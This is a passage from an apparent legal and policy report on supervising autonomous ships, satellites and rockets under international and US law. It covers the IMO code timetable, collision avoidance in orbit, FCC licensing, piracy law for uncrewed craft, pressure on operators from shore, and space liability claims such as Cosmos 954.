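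The adopted text answers part of this. It describes autonomous equipment as acting without intervention "under specified conditions", which allows for a person to watch and step in when the conditions change. It also defines a remote operator as a qualified person, so a computer could not fill that role. But under the code, the people in charge should "always be able and prepared to take over", a standard that a ship designed to spend a week out of contact could not meet. The code treats the lack of a supervisor as an abnormal situation, to which the main response is the fallback state. It therefore offers little guidance for machines such as Ran, which have to keep working while nobody can reach them.

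### The timetable to a binding code

IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). At the May 2026 session, several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept the dates but accepted that it might have to revisit them.

Governments are meant to use the years in between to collect evidence in an "experience-building phase". The working group ran out of time in May and did not discuss how this phase would operate. The committee has asked for proposals for its next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026 according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of early December, there is no framework for the phase. The working group is due to draft one at that session, along with a reporting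 template and a design for a shared data repository.

The trials will produce little evidence at first. Japan's programme, one of the larger ones, currently uses four ships and two operations centres. DNV adds that IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete. Some delegates said in May that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. If the trials run late, IMO will have to choose between meeting the target and protecting the quality of the rules.

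### Contact gaps and signal delay in orbit

A ship can usually keep a satellite link open throughout its voyage, but a satellite in low orbit may be out of contact for most of each orbit, because a ground station can communicate with it only while it is above the horizon. *Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) assumes that a simulated small satellite has ten minutes of contact in each 96-minute orbit. The satellite travels about 39,000 kilometres during the 86 minutes without contact. More ground stations or relay satellites shorten the gap, so a regulator can treat its length as the operator's choice and ask for a shorter one.

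Operators can shorten gaps in contact by adding equipment, but they cannot shorten the signal delay. This delay is negligible in low orbit. The round trip for a command and its reply takes about a quarter of a second for a geostationary satellite, about 2.6 seconds for the Moon and up to 44 minutes for Mars.

The two problems call for different licence conditions. For a satellite in low orbit, the regulator can compare the longest gap in contact with how quickly a fault could become dangerous. If a battery fault could disable the satellite within 20 minutes and the gap is 86 minutes, the satellite must detect and deal with the fault itself. A spacecraft near Mars must make every urgent decision itself, and the operator can supervise it only by reviewing past decisions and changing the instructions for future ones.

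### The duty to be able to stop transmitting

For decades, the Radio Regulations, a treaty administered by the International Telecommunication Union, have required every space station to carry devices that can immediately stop its radio emissions on command. The rule is meant to protect other users, because a satellite that cannot be made to stop transmitting may block a frequency over a third of the globe.

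Galaxy 15 shows the weakness of the rule, because it would have met a licence condition based on its equipment even during the months when it accepted no commands. The FCC's traditional version is broader and accepts ground commands, timers or even the life of the battery, provided that transmissions are certain to stop. A timer can still stop transmissions when the command link has failed, so Intelsat's 21-day patch was a better safeguard than more powerful ground transmitters.

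A satellite that stops transmitting continues along its orbit, and any software on board may keep running, but its operator no longer receives data about its status. If the satellite might collide with another, losing that data could increase the risk. The radio rule deals with interference, so a regulator worried about movement or computation needs a separate condition for each.

### Rockets that destroy themselves

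Rockets are the clearest example of regulators letting a machine make a drastic decision. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground tracked the rocket and sent a destruct command if it threatened a populated area. That required tracking equipment, a reliable radio link and a decision within seconds. An autonomous flight termination system makes this decision on board. Its computers compare the rocket's position and speed with limits loaded before launch, and destroy or shut down the rocket if it crosses them. SpaceX first relied on such a system for an operational Falcon 9 launch in February 2017.

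The older method could destroy a safe rocket or fail to destroy a dangerous one. In May 2017 safety officials destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket four minutes after launch because they had lost its tracking data. The rocket had been flying correctly, and the fault was in a contractor's ground equipment. An onboard system would not have needed the link to the ground. The result could have been much worse if the rocket had been dangerous and the command transmitter had failed, because officials could not have destroyed it.

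Even if the decision to end a flight is made on board, the rest of the termination system may not work as intended. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the termination system fired its explosives after the rocket lost control, but the vehicle stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds longer than expected. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, closed its investigation with 63 corrective actions, including more testing of the termination system. A regulator has to see the whole sequence tested, from the detection of a fault to the physical result.

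Nobody approves the destruction when it happens, but humans have already made the important choice by setting the limits, which the regulator reviews before launch. This works because the limits are few and explicit, so engineers can run the software against thousands of simulated failures and check each result. Software that has learned from data how to steer has no such list to review. An operator could still pair it with a simple system of this kind, which acts only when the machine leaves its permitted area, whatever the reason for the manoeuvre.

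### Satellites that avoid collisions by themselves

Destroying a satellite would create debris, so the usual safety measure in orbit is to move out of the way. The European Space Agency (ESA) had to do this on 2 September 2019, when its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus was due to pass close to a satellite in SpaceX's Starlink network. Five days earlier, the estimated chance of a collision had been about one in 50,000, and SpaceX had told ESA by email that it did not plan to act. The estimate then rose above one in 1,000, ten times ESA's threshold for a manoeuvre. A fault in SpaceX's paging system prevented ESA's later warnings from reaching the company's engineer on duty. ESA raised the orbit of Aeolus, and the two satellites passed safely.

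SpaceX has since automated the process. Each Starlink satellite receives predictions of close approaches and plans its own avoidance manoeuvres. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, puts the number of manoeuvres at tens of thousands in the first half of 2024. SpaceX later reported to the FCC about 144,000 for the six months to May 2025 and roughly 300,000 for 2025 as a whole, or one every two minutes, which is too many for a control room to handle by email. Part of the increase comes from SpaceX moving its satellites at a much lower level of risk than most operators do.

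Ormsbee argues that automation has made the Outer Space Treaty's duty to consult before harmful interference unworkable, because machines decide too quickly for governments to talk. He proposes that the machines consult each other and that operators disclose how far they rely on automation. Disclosure is more urgent, because operators usually learn of a close approach hours or days in advance but often don't know what the other satellite will do. In the Aeolus case, the two sides had five days, but coordination failed because one of them missed a message.

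In 2021, when a Starlink satellite and a OneWeb satellite approached each other, OneWeb asked SpaceX to switch off automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could plan its own manoeuvre around a satellite with a predictable path. The companies later disagreed about how close the satellites had come. China's space station also moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites. China complained to the United Nations that, in one case, the Starlink satellite had been manoeuvring continuously and its strategy was unknown.

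At sea, the collision regulations specify which of two ships must give way, and the code for autonomous ships requires compliance with them. No binding equivalent exists in orbit, but operators can agree on a rule between themselves. Under a 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft, which hold their course. A licensing state could require its operators to make such agreements and to publish their planned manoeuvres. That would serve the purpose of consultation better than a rushed exchange before each encounter, because the governments or operators would settle the rule once and the machines would apply it.

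### The gap in American supervision

The United States has more commercial satellites than any other country, but no agency has clear authority over everything they do in space. The FAA licenses launches and re-entries and reviews the payload before launch. The FCC licenses radio use, and the Department of Commerce licenses cameras that observe the Earth. A company that launches a robot to repair other companies' satellites may need all three approvals, yet none would clearly cover how the robot behaves when it grips a satellite. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty nevertheless obliges the United States to authorise and continuously supervise the company's activity.

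The FCC has filled part of the gap because nearly every satellite needs a radio. In 2017 it refused to license four very small satellites from the American company Swarm Technologies because it doubted that others could track them reliably. Swarm launched them from India anyway in January 2018. The FCC later obtained $900,000 from Swarm, a strong deterrent for a small company, but the satellites were already in orbit.

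On 22 July 2026 the FCC voted 3–0 to replace its satellite licensing rules. DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026) describes the move from the old rules, Part 25, to a new Part 100, and proposals for further changes. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2025) had already set out the aim of a "licensing assembly line" that handles applications faster. According to the FCC's summary, the order changes licence lengths, the bonds that operators must post, and the procedure for competing applications.

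Regulators can approve satellites faster without weakening supervision if they keep the important conditions. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Set to Consider Rewrite of Satellite Licensing Rules* reported before the vote that the existing rules on debris would stay. The draft order also added a duty for operators to share data on their satellites' positions and movements. That duty could prevent another encounter like the one with Aeolus if operators share their planned manoeuvres as well as their current orbits.

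The FCC's power to impose such duties is disputed. Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update*, a law firm's newsletter, reported in March 2026 that the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Science Committee considered parts of the plan unlawful. They argued that Congress gave the FCC authority over radio spectrum and interference, and that the agency cannot use radio licences to regulate safety in orbit. A 2024 Supreme Court ruling strengthens their position, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The two repeated their objection the day before the vote and threatened legislation or oversight action. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, defended the order as a framework for larger-scale commercial activity.

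The objection has some force in American law, but if a court upheld it before Congress acted, the gap would widen. The court might strike down the FCC's debris and data-sharing rules, and no other agency clearly has the authority to replace them. This would most affect new kinds of mission, including the orbital data centres that SpaceX has asked the FCC to approve.

The Office of Space Commerce, part of the Department of Commerce, has proposed a "Space Commerce Certification" for activities that existing licences do not clearly cover. These include satellite servicing, debris removal, private space stations, manufacturing in space and orbital computing, according to Akin's July 2026 issue. The office would review each mission's safety, its effect on national security and its compatibility with international obligations. Its director told a House subcommittee that it could become a "one-stop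 shop" alongside the existing licences.

Because the certification would be voluntary, it is a poor way to meet a duty to supervise. A careful company would apply because insurers and customers might value the certificate, but a company with something to hide could stay away, and the government would be no better able to stop it than before. The office's resources are also uncertain. The administration asked for $11 million for the 2027 financial year, while the spending bills in the House and Senate would provide $50 million and $60 million. Unlike reviewing an application, supervising a robot that may work in orbit for ten years requires staff for the whole period.

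## Stopping someone else's system, on the spot or from shore

A licence gives a government control over its own operators, but it does little for a state whose coast, shipping or satellites are at risk from a machine that another state licensed. The threatened state can ask the other government to act, and normally should. If that government refuses or responds too late, the threatened state can try to stop the machine where it is, or put pressure on the people and businesses on land that keep it running. International law allows direct interference in only a few situations. Pressure on people and businesses on land raises fewer legal problems because it relies on a state's ordinary authority over its own territory and nationals, but it is slow.

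### The right of visit

A warship may not normally board a foreign ship on the high seas. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows boarding if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, the slave trade or certain unauthorised broadcasting, is stateless, or secretly shares the warship's nationality. Other treaties can add grounds, and the flag state can always consent. Warships and government ships on non-commercial service are immune.

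The list does not include dangerous navigation or, as Hartmann points out in *When sabotage becomes piracy*, sabotage. A naval officer who watches a foreign ship drag its anchor towards a seabed cable has no express right to board it on the high seas. An uncrewed freighter that kept forcing other vessels off course would have the same protection, provided it had a flag.

Even a lawful visit to an uncrewed ship would be difficult. Boarding officers first check a ship's documents, and search further only if they remain suspicious. With no one aboard to slow the engines, lower a ladder or produce the papers, the officers need help from the remote operations centre, which may itself be under suspicion. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship must be compensated for any loss or damage, so a navy would want good evidence before cutting into the control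 room of a moving ship.

### Piracy with nobody on board

States have much wider powers against pirates. Under Article 105, any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and arrest the people on board, and that state's courts may decide the penalties. Article 101 defines piracy as illegal violence, detention or plunder committed for private ends by "the crew or the passengers" of a privately owned ship or aircraft. On the high seas, the target must be another ship or aircraft, or people or property on board it.

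Petrig (2021), in *Autonomous offender ships and international maritime security law*, applies this definition to remote-controlled speedboats that Houthi rebels in Yemen had packed with explosives. In early 2017, one of them struck the Saudi frigate *Al Madinah* and killed two sailors. In Petrig's view, the boats easily qualify as ships because the lawyers who drafted the definition in the 1950s expected its meaning to evolve with technology, and one of them was already worried about pirates using flying boats.

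The word "crew" causes more trouble. Its origin and context suggest that a crew must be on board. The text goes back to a 1932 Harvard draft, whose drafters had no reason to imagine a ship without people, and "crew" appears next to "passengers", who are on board by definition. The argument against this reading is that Article 101 uses the phrase "on board" only for the victim's ship.

Petrig argues that a state can defensibly treat a remote operator as crew in order to visit a boat or seize it as property. Doing so in a criminal trial is harder to defend, because people must be able to tell in advance what the law forbids, and most legal systems prohibit judges from extending a crime by analogy. If prosecutors relied directly on Article 101, the outcome would depend on how strictly their own courts apply those rules. Petrig would prefer parliaments to name remote crews in their piracy laws.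 Counting remote operators as crew would seldom affect the power of arrest on the high seas, because that power does not extend to an operator on land, and an operator on a nearby ship would generally be on board a pirate ship in the ordinary sense.

Two expert bodies have since favoured the broader reading. The Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, resolved in *Piracy, Present Problems* (2023) that using an autonomous or remotely operated craft does not change how Article 101 applies. Fife (2026), in *Prevention and Repression of Piracy and Armed Robbery at Sea*, reported that the International Law Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted an article to similar effect. It covers piracy "by or against" such craft, and the committee took "autonomous" to include vessels controlled by artificial intelligence. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal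 on the First Report*, had urged his fellow commissioners to present the provision as confirming the existing definition. That is sensible, since a confirmation is useful immediately, whereas a new rule would have to wait for states to accept it. The draft is still unfinished and is not legally binding.

The draft also keeps the old words "crew or the passengers" but does not specify who counts as the crew of a boat steered by software. The people who sent it out are the best candidates. Under Article 101, intentionally facilitating an act of piracy is itself piracy, and the Institute of International Law considers that a person can do this from land.

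The requirement that piracy be committed for private ends is a further obstacle. Some lawyers think this excludes political violence, so the Houthi attacks would not be piracy. Others think any act that no state has authorised meets the requirement. On both views a state's own attack is not piracy, which leaves a problem when a government attacks with an unmarked drone and denies responsibility. Hartmann argues that affected states may treat such an attack as piracy so long as nobody can prove a government was behind it. This would close the gap, but a navy that acted on it would be taking a risk. If the drone turned out to be a government's, it might be immune from seizure, and under Article 106 a state that seizes a ship without adequate grounds is liable to the ship's flag state.

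A malfunction is not piracy on any of these readings, because nobody is pursuing private ends when a freighter rams a yacht after its software misreads the radar. Hackers who took over the freighter from land would have private ends, but they might not be pirates, because most lawyers think piracy on the high seas requires an attack from one ship on another. The arbitrators in the *Arctic Sunrise* case of 2015, about Russia's seizure of a Greenpeace ship, called this an essential requirement. The commission's drafting committee considered adding "maritime cybercrime" to its article, found the term too broad, and left the matter for its commentary.

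### Broadcasts and oil

Under Article 109, unauthorised broadcasting means sending radio or television programmes to the general public from a ship or installation on the high seas, in breach of international regulations. Shearer (2017), in *Piracy*, notes that "pirate radio" is not true piracy, and the powers to stop it are correspondingly narrower. Only states with a connection to the broadcasting may act: the flag state or state of registry, the home state of anyone involved, any state where people can receive the broadcasts, and any state whose authorised radio services suffer interference. Such a state may arrest the ship and the people on it, and seize the transmitter. This is one of the few rules of the sea that suit an uncrewed ship well, because it depends on the signal and not on who is aboard. But it covers only programmes for the public, so a ship that relayed private data would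 fall outside it.

The law on oil spills grew out of the wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*. *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* recounts that on 18 March 1967 the ship, carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, ran onto a reef between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End. The ship was Liberian and lay outside British territorial waters. After attempts to refloat it failed and the hull began to break up, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the oil.

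Two years later governments agreed a convention for such cases, in force since 1975. It lets a coastal state act on the high seas after a maritime casualty if its coast or related interests are in grave and imminent danger of oil pollution. The state may do only what is necessary, and must first consult the flag state and the owners of the ship or cargo, according to IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*. In an extreme emergency it can act without consulting anyone. A 1973 protocol extended the power to other harmful substances. Warships and government ships on non-commercial service are exempt.

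The convention works quite well for a large uncrewed ship, because the coastal state does not have to prove that anyone did anything wrong. LegaCarta's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* defines a casualty to include collisions, strandings and other incidents of navigation. A loaded tanker that had lost its control link and was drifting towards a beach would very probably qualify. A tanker that had lost its link in mid-ocean, with no coast in danger, would not justify intervention. Nor would a small research robot, which carries too little to threaten a coastline.

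### The glider off Subic Bay

None of these powers covered the Chinese navy's seizure of an American underwater glider in December 2016. The glider had finished a pre-programmed survey, and the crew of the survey ship USNS *Bowditch* was recovering it. According to Cronk's *Chinese Seize US Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, a Chinese submarine rescue vessel launched a small boat and picked it up first. China returned it four days later.

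The U.S. Department of Defense maintained that the glider was a "sovereign immune vessel" and that its seizure was unlawful in *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016). Kraska and Pedrozo (2016) set out the reasoning in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea*. The glider could not be a warship, because the convention's definition requires a crew. But treaties define vessels broadly enough to include it, and a vessel that a government uses only for non-commercial purposes is immune even if it is not a warship.

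China's defence ministry called the glider an unidentified device and said its sailors had removed it to protect passing ships, according to Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016). The ministry also objected to American military surveys in what it called Chinese waters. Yan (2016), writing at a Chinese research institute, made a fuller legal argument in *The US Underwater Drone is not Entitled to Sovereign Immunity*. Yan agreed that the glider was not a warship, but denied that it was a ship of any kind, because the US Navy uses such craft for reconnaissance and not for transport. Yan considered "machine" or "robot" a better description, and argued that the convention grants immunity only to ships.

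Yan may be right about the category, but that would not justify the seizure. If the glider was merely equipment, it still belonged to the US Navy, and China needed some right to take it. The safety explanation is weak because the owner's ship was there to collect the glider. *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017) notes that no Chinese statement about the seizure asserted jurisdiction over the waters where it took place, which were outside the line marking China's claims in the South China Sea. Fravel (2016), in *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone*, saw the seizure as purely political. If so, clearer rules on the status of gliders would not have prevented it. The glider was also an easy target because it had no crew to endanger.

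### No boarding and no salvage in orbit

No treaty gives states a right of visit to satellites or other craft in orbit. The closest provision, Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, applies only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, where it opens stations and equipment to visits from other parties on a reciprocal basis and with advance notice.

Space law has no equivalent of salvage. At sea, anyone who voluntarily saves a ship in danger can claim a reward from its owner, even without a contract, unless the owner or master has reasonably forbidden the attempt. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, an object's location in space doesn't affect who owns it, and the state of registry keeps jurisdiction over it. There is no time limit, so a satellite that stopped working in 1975 still has an owner. A company that removed it without permission would be interfering with another's property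 and with the registering state's authority, even if the removal helped other operators.

Many of the heaviest derelict objects in low orbit are Soviet rocket stages, and under this rule a Japanese or American company could not lawfully bring one down without Russia's consent. Removal missions have so far kept to friendly targets. In 2024 the Japanese company Astroscale flew a spacecraft to within about 15 metres of a dead Japanese rocket stage to inspect it. Often nobody knows whose consent is needed to remove a small fragment.

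Critics of the consent rule point out that it protects junk to everyone else's detriment. Governments defend it because a machine that can grip a dead satellite can also grip a working one, and because even a dead satellite may contain secrets. Given these concerns, a general right of removal looks unlikely. States could make more use of advance consent, for instance by declaring when they register an object that anyone may remove it once it has been silent for a certain number of years.

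Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to hold "appropriate international consultations" before it or its nationals go ahead with an activity that the state has reason to believe could cause harmful interference with other states' peaceful activities. A state that fears interference from another state's plans may request consultations. The article does not require the two sides to agree or set a deadline.

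The duty to consult also applies to plans, so it is poorly suited to dealing with a satellite that has already malfunctioned. Nobody planned Galaxy 15's drift in 2010, but a state proposing to push the satellite aside would have been planning an activity and would therefore have had to consult. Even after consulting, that state would still have needed consent to touch the satellite.

### Shijian-21 and the growth of reach

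Until recently the question was theoretical in the geostationary belt, because nobody could take hold of a satellite there. In February 2020 an American servicing craft, MEV-1, docked with the communications satellite Intelsat 901 under a contract with Intelsat and took over its steering. In January 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21, launched the previous October, attached itself to a dead Chinese navigation satellite, Beidou-2 G2, and towed it into an orbit that rose about 3,000 kilometres above the belt. A commercial tracking company noticed when the two began to move together. Shijian-21 then released the dead satellite and returned to the belt.

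China needed nobody's consent to move its own satellite. But the manoeuvre showed that a state could pull a satellite out of the belt without any help from the satellite, and the same could be done to a foreign one. A government faced with another Galaxy 15 might therefore have an option that did not exist in 2010. It would be slow unless a suitable spacecraft was already in orbit with fuel to spare, and a target that was tumbling or still firing its thrusters would be much harder to catch. For a satellite that drifts for months, though, getting permission could soon be the main obstacle.

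### Necessity and countermeasures

A state that acts without permission might argue that the situation excused it. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility include two relevant excuses.

The first is necessity, under Article 25. A state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, provided the breach does not seriously damage an essential interest of the state it owes the obligation to, or of the international community. A state that helped cause the situation cannot rely on necessity. The commission's commentary gives Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* as an example. Britain had tried other methods, the danger to its coast was extreme, and no government protested.

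"The only way" is a demanding condition. If a dead satellite were on course to hit a crewed space station, the peril would be grave, but the station can usually move, and when it can, necessity would not excuse destroying the satellite. Nor would necessity have excused destroying Galaxy 15, because the operators of neighbouring satellites avoided it for months by manoeuvring and rerouting their signals. Necessity is more likely to excuse stopping an uncrewed ship that is hours from hitting an offshore gas platform and whose operators are not responding, because workers can leave the platform but can't move it out of the way.

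Under Articles 49 to 54, a state injured by another state's breach may take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards that state to make it comply. It must normally demand compliance first, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate, temporary and as far as possible reversible, and they may not involve force.

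To justify countermeasures, the injured state has to show that a state, and not just a company, broke the law. This is difficult with a private ship at sea but easier in space, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities there. If a foreign company's satellite kept jamming a weather service and its government refused to intervene, the injured state might be entitled to jam the satellite's control of that payload until the interference stopped. It could not blow up the satellite, because that would be irreversible and would endanger other satellites. Countermeasures are meant to change a government's behaviour, so they are pointless if the government is willing to help but its company has lost contact with the machine. The injured state could then rely only on a plea of necessity.

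### Cutting off pirate radio

Where boarding is unlawful or impractical, a state can still act against whatever the machine needs from land. The longest use of this method was the European campaign against offshore radio. Radio Caroline began broadcasting pop music from a ship off the Essex coast in March 1964, when the BBC played little of it, and other stations soon followed. The ships stayed outside territorial waters. Article 109 did not yet exist, so the British navy had no treaty right to board a foreign ship for broadcasting.

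In January 1965 members of the Council of Europe signed an agreement in Strasbourg to punish anyone who ran an offshore broadcasting station or knowingly helped one. Helping included supplying or repairing equipment, delivering food and fuel, carrying people to and from the ship, making programmes, and placing or selling advertisements. A party could apply these rules to anyone on its territory and to its own nationals anywhere, so it never had to claim authority over a foreign ship.

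Britain's version, the Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act, took effect on 15 August 1967. By then nearly all the British stations had closed, including Radio London, Caroline's largest rival. They depended on advertising, mostly from British companies that would not risk prosecution. Six weeks later the BBC opened its own pop station, Radio 1, which took away much of the remaining demand.

Caroline kept broadcasting. It moved its supply operation to the Netherlands, which had not yet passed a similar law, but it lost most of its big advertisers. It went off the air in March 1968, when a Dutch tug company towed both its ships to Amsterdam over unpaid bills. The station returned in the 1970s, and when the Netherlands banned offshore broadcasting in 1974, it found supplies elsewhere. In the 1980s it raised part of its money by selling airtime to American religious broadcasters, who were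 beyond the reach of European law.

In August 1989 Dutch officials boarded Radio Caroline's ship in international waters and removed or wrecked much of its equipment. The station was broadcasting again by October. Its offshore transmissions ended in November 1990, shortly before a new British law gave officials power to board such ships. Caroline is now a licensed station.

The campaign destroyed an industry within three years but took more than two decades to silence one station. For most purposes that counts as success, because a few hours of pop music from a leaking ship did little harm, but it would be a poor result against a machine that was dangerous in itself. The agreement also had a gap as long as one convenient country stayed outside it, and a station whose staff would put up with the cold, irregular pay and possible prosecution could keep broadcasting with very little. An uncrewed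 ship would need even less, because it would have no crew to feed or relieve.

### Why HavenCo failed

In 1967 the pirate broadcaster Roy Bates took over a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast and defended it against rival broadcasters with petrol bombs, according to Social Media Collective's *Why data havens don't work* (2012). He declared it the Principality of Sealand. In 2000 American entrepreneurs opened a company there, HavenCo, to host data that other countries might want to suppress. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) gives the full history.

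HavenCo was easier to reach than its publicity suggested. In 1987 Britain had extended its territorial sea from three nautical miles to twelve, which put the platform well inside British waters. No country recognised Sealand as a state. Fuel for the generators came by boat, and the company's internet traffic passed through networks on land, whose owners had to obey local law.

But the British government did not need to use any of this. HavenCo attracted only about a dozen customers, mainly gambling sites. A business that wanted protection from its own government gained little by moving a server offshore, because its staff, bank accounts and users stayed where they were, and a court could order the owners to hand over data wherever it was stored. Customers without that worry could find faster and cheaper hosting on land.

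HavenCo's other weakness was its relationship with its landlords, the Bates family. Grimmelmann, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, observes that any business depends on the rule of law where it operates, since a government that can change the rules at will can take everything. HavenCo's founders fell out with the family over money and what the servers could host, and the family took control of the business. The platform had no independent court to hear a complaint. By 2008 HavenCo had gone offline. Grimmelmann concludes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2011) that the company set out to undermine laws while taking law itself too much for granted.

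### Inspections in port

Merchant ships are much easier to control from shore because they have to enter ports. A foreign ship in port is on the port state's territory, so the *Lotus* rule against enforcement abroad no longer protects it. Inspectors can check its certificates, examine it more closely if they find clear grounds for concern, and detain it until the owner fixes the problems. Regional agreements let governments share this work. Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, authorities in Europe and Canada pool their inspection results, inspect risky ships more often, and can ban a ship from their ports after repeated detentions. A flag state cannot get better treatment for its ships by staying out of a safety treaty.

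This makes up for much of the weak supervision by flag states. An uncrewed freighter that misbehaved on the high seas would be safe from boarding there, but a port could hold it when it arrived. A port state can also set conditions for entry. Provided it did not discriminate, it could require autonomous ships to hand over their logs or to hold a certificate under the new IMO code, even though the code is voluntary. If several large ports did this together, owners would have a strong reason to comply whatever their flag state thought.

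Inspectors are used to checking lifeboats, engines and crew records. They would need new skills to assess navigation software, since a visual check reveals little about it. The people to question may be in an operations centre in a third country. Owners can also choose their ports, as the shadow fleet does by trading largely between countries that tolerate it. Because a port state can detain a ship only after it arrives, detention can prevent accidents only on later voyages.

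### What gives the land a hold on a machine

How much pressure a state can apply depends mostly on how often the machine needs something from land and how many other places could provide it. A pirate radio ship needed food, fuel, staff and advertisers every week, and suffered when the nearest countries refused. A container ship needs a port, usually a large one. A glider has to return for new batteries, but perhaps only twice a year, and any small boat can relaunch it. A satellite makes its own electricity and needs no deliveries, but it does need a ground station to send commands and, if it is commercial, customers and permission to use radio frequencies in those customers' countries.

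Autonomy removes some of these needs, above all the need for people on board, but the system still needs money. A machine built to earn money is vulnerable to having its revenue cut off, as the British pirate stations were. One run out of conviction, or for a government, is much less vulnerable. Authorities also have more leverage if they can find the owner and the owner has something to lose. HavenCo's customers, for example, were still within reach on land even if their servers were at sea.

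Pressure of this kind works on people, who then have to act on the machine. Freezing a satellite company's accounts may force it to switch off an offending transmitter, or it may bankrupt the company and put the only engineers who can shut the transmitter down out of work. Before a government cuts off an operator, it should know which outcome is more likely and, if necessary, pay to keep the control room open.

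## Claiming compensation for damage

Stopping a machine does not compensate the people it has already harmed, and the rules on who pays differ between orbit, the ground and the sea. Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a launching state liable for damage its space object causes to another party or that party's people, on Earth, in the air or in space. The article contains no procedure, deadline or definition of damage, so governments added these in the Liability Convention of 1972. By the end of November 2024, the convention had 100 parties and the treaty 115 (Li, *Autonomizing Outer Space*, UC Irvine Law Review, 2025). If either the victim's state or the launching state has not joined the convention, the victim's state can rely only on Article VII.

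### How a claim works

Only a state can claim under the convention, so if a falling satellite destroys a farmer's barn, the farmer has to persuade a government to take up the case. Under the treaty texts collected by the United Nations (2002), the farmer's state of nationality may claim first. If it does not, the state where the barn stood may do so, and after that the state where the farmer permanently lives. If all three decline, the farmer can still sue in the launching state's courts. A government need not try those courts before claiming under the convention, but it cannot pursue a claim for the same damage in both at once.

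The convention does not cover the launching state's own nationals. It also excludes foreigners who are taking part in the object's operation, or who are near a planned launch or recovery area at the launching state's invitation.

The claimant state presents its claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. If it did not know these facts at first, the year starts when it learned, or should have learned, them. The deadline applies even if the full extent of the damage is not yet known, but the state may revise its claim later.

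If talks have not settled the claim within a year of the claimant submitting its documents, either side can demand a Claims Commission. Each side appoints one member and they choose the chair together. If they cannot agree on a chair, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. A state cannot block the process by refusing to appoint its member, because the chair can then decide alone. If every stage takes the full time allowed, the award comes about three and a half years after the damage. The award is binding only if the two states have agreed to be bound. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. The commission must publish the award, which puts some pressure on a state that would prefer not to pay.

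### Absolute liability, fault and shared liability

Absolute liability covers damage on the Earth's surface and to aircraft in flight. The claimant has to show only that the space object caused the damage. The launching state is liable even if software made the decision that led to it. Compensation has no upper limit and should restore the victim to the position they would have been in without the damage. The launching state can reduce what it owes only by proving that the claimant's side contributed intentionally or through gross negligence. It cannot use this defence if its activity broke international law.

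If one state's space object damages another's anywhere other than on the Earth's surface, the launching state pays only if the damage was due to its fault or that of "persons for whom it is responsible". The convention therefore protects people on the ground better than it protects satellite owners.

One accident can fall under both rules. *Nuclear Liability Beyond Earth* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes a hypothetical reactor accident on the Moon that injures people in a nearby rover and causes radioactive damage on Earth. Only the rover's state would have to prove fault. The post argues that the space and nuclear treaties, even together, do not conclusively settle who pays.

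When states launch an object jointly, the victim's state can claim full compensation for damage from any one of them, which can then recover a share from the others. Launching states may agree in advance how to divide the cost, but the agreement does not bind the victim. Britain and New Zealand have a non-binding arrangement for assigning responsibility in joint missions to service satellites or remove debris, according to EconoTimes' *UK Publishes Summary of UK-New Zealand Satellite-Servicing Liability Framework* (2026). The arrangement leaves insurance to separate agreements for each mission.

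### Cosmos 954

As of November 2024, the only formal claim made under the convention was Canada's against the Soviet Union over Cosmos 954, a satellite carrying a nuclear reactor. The satellite malfunctioned soon after its launch in September 1977 and broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978, scattering debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canada's statement of claim, which appears in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), records that all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some at lethal levels. Canada complained that the Soviet government had given no warning of the re-entry and had taken months to answer urgent questions about the reactor.

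The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that Canada left out staff and equipment costs it would have had to pay anyway, and asked for no interest. The debris had not hit anyone or destroyed a building, so Canada argued that contaminating land and making it unfit for use was "damage to property". It also argued that it had a duty to limit the harm, and that the intrusion violated its sovereignty.

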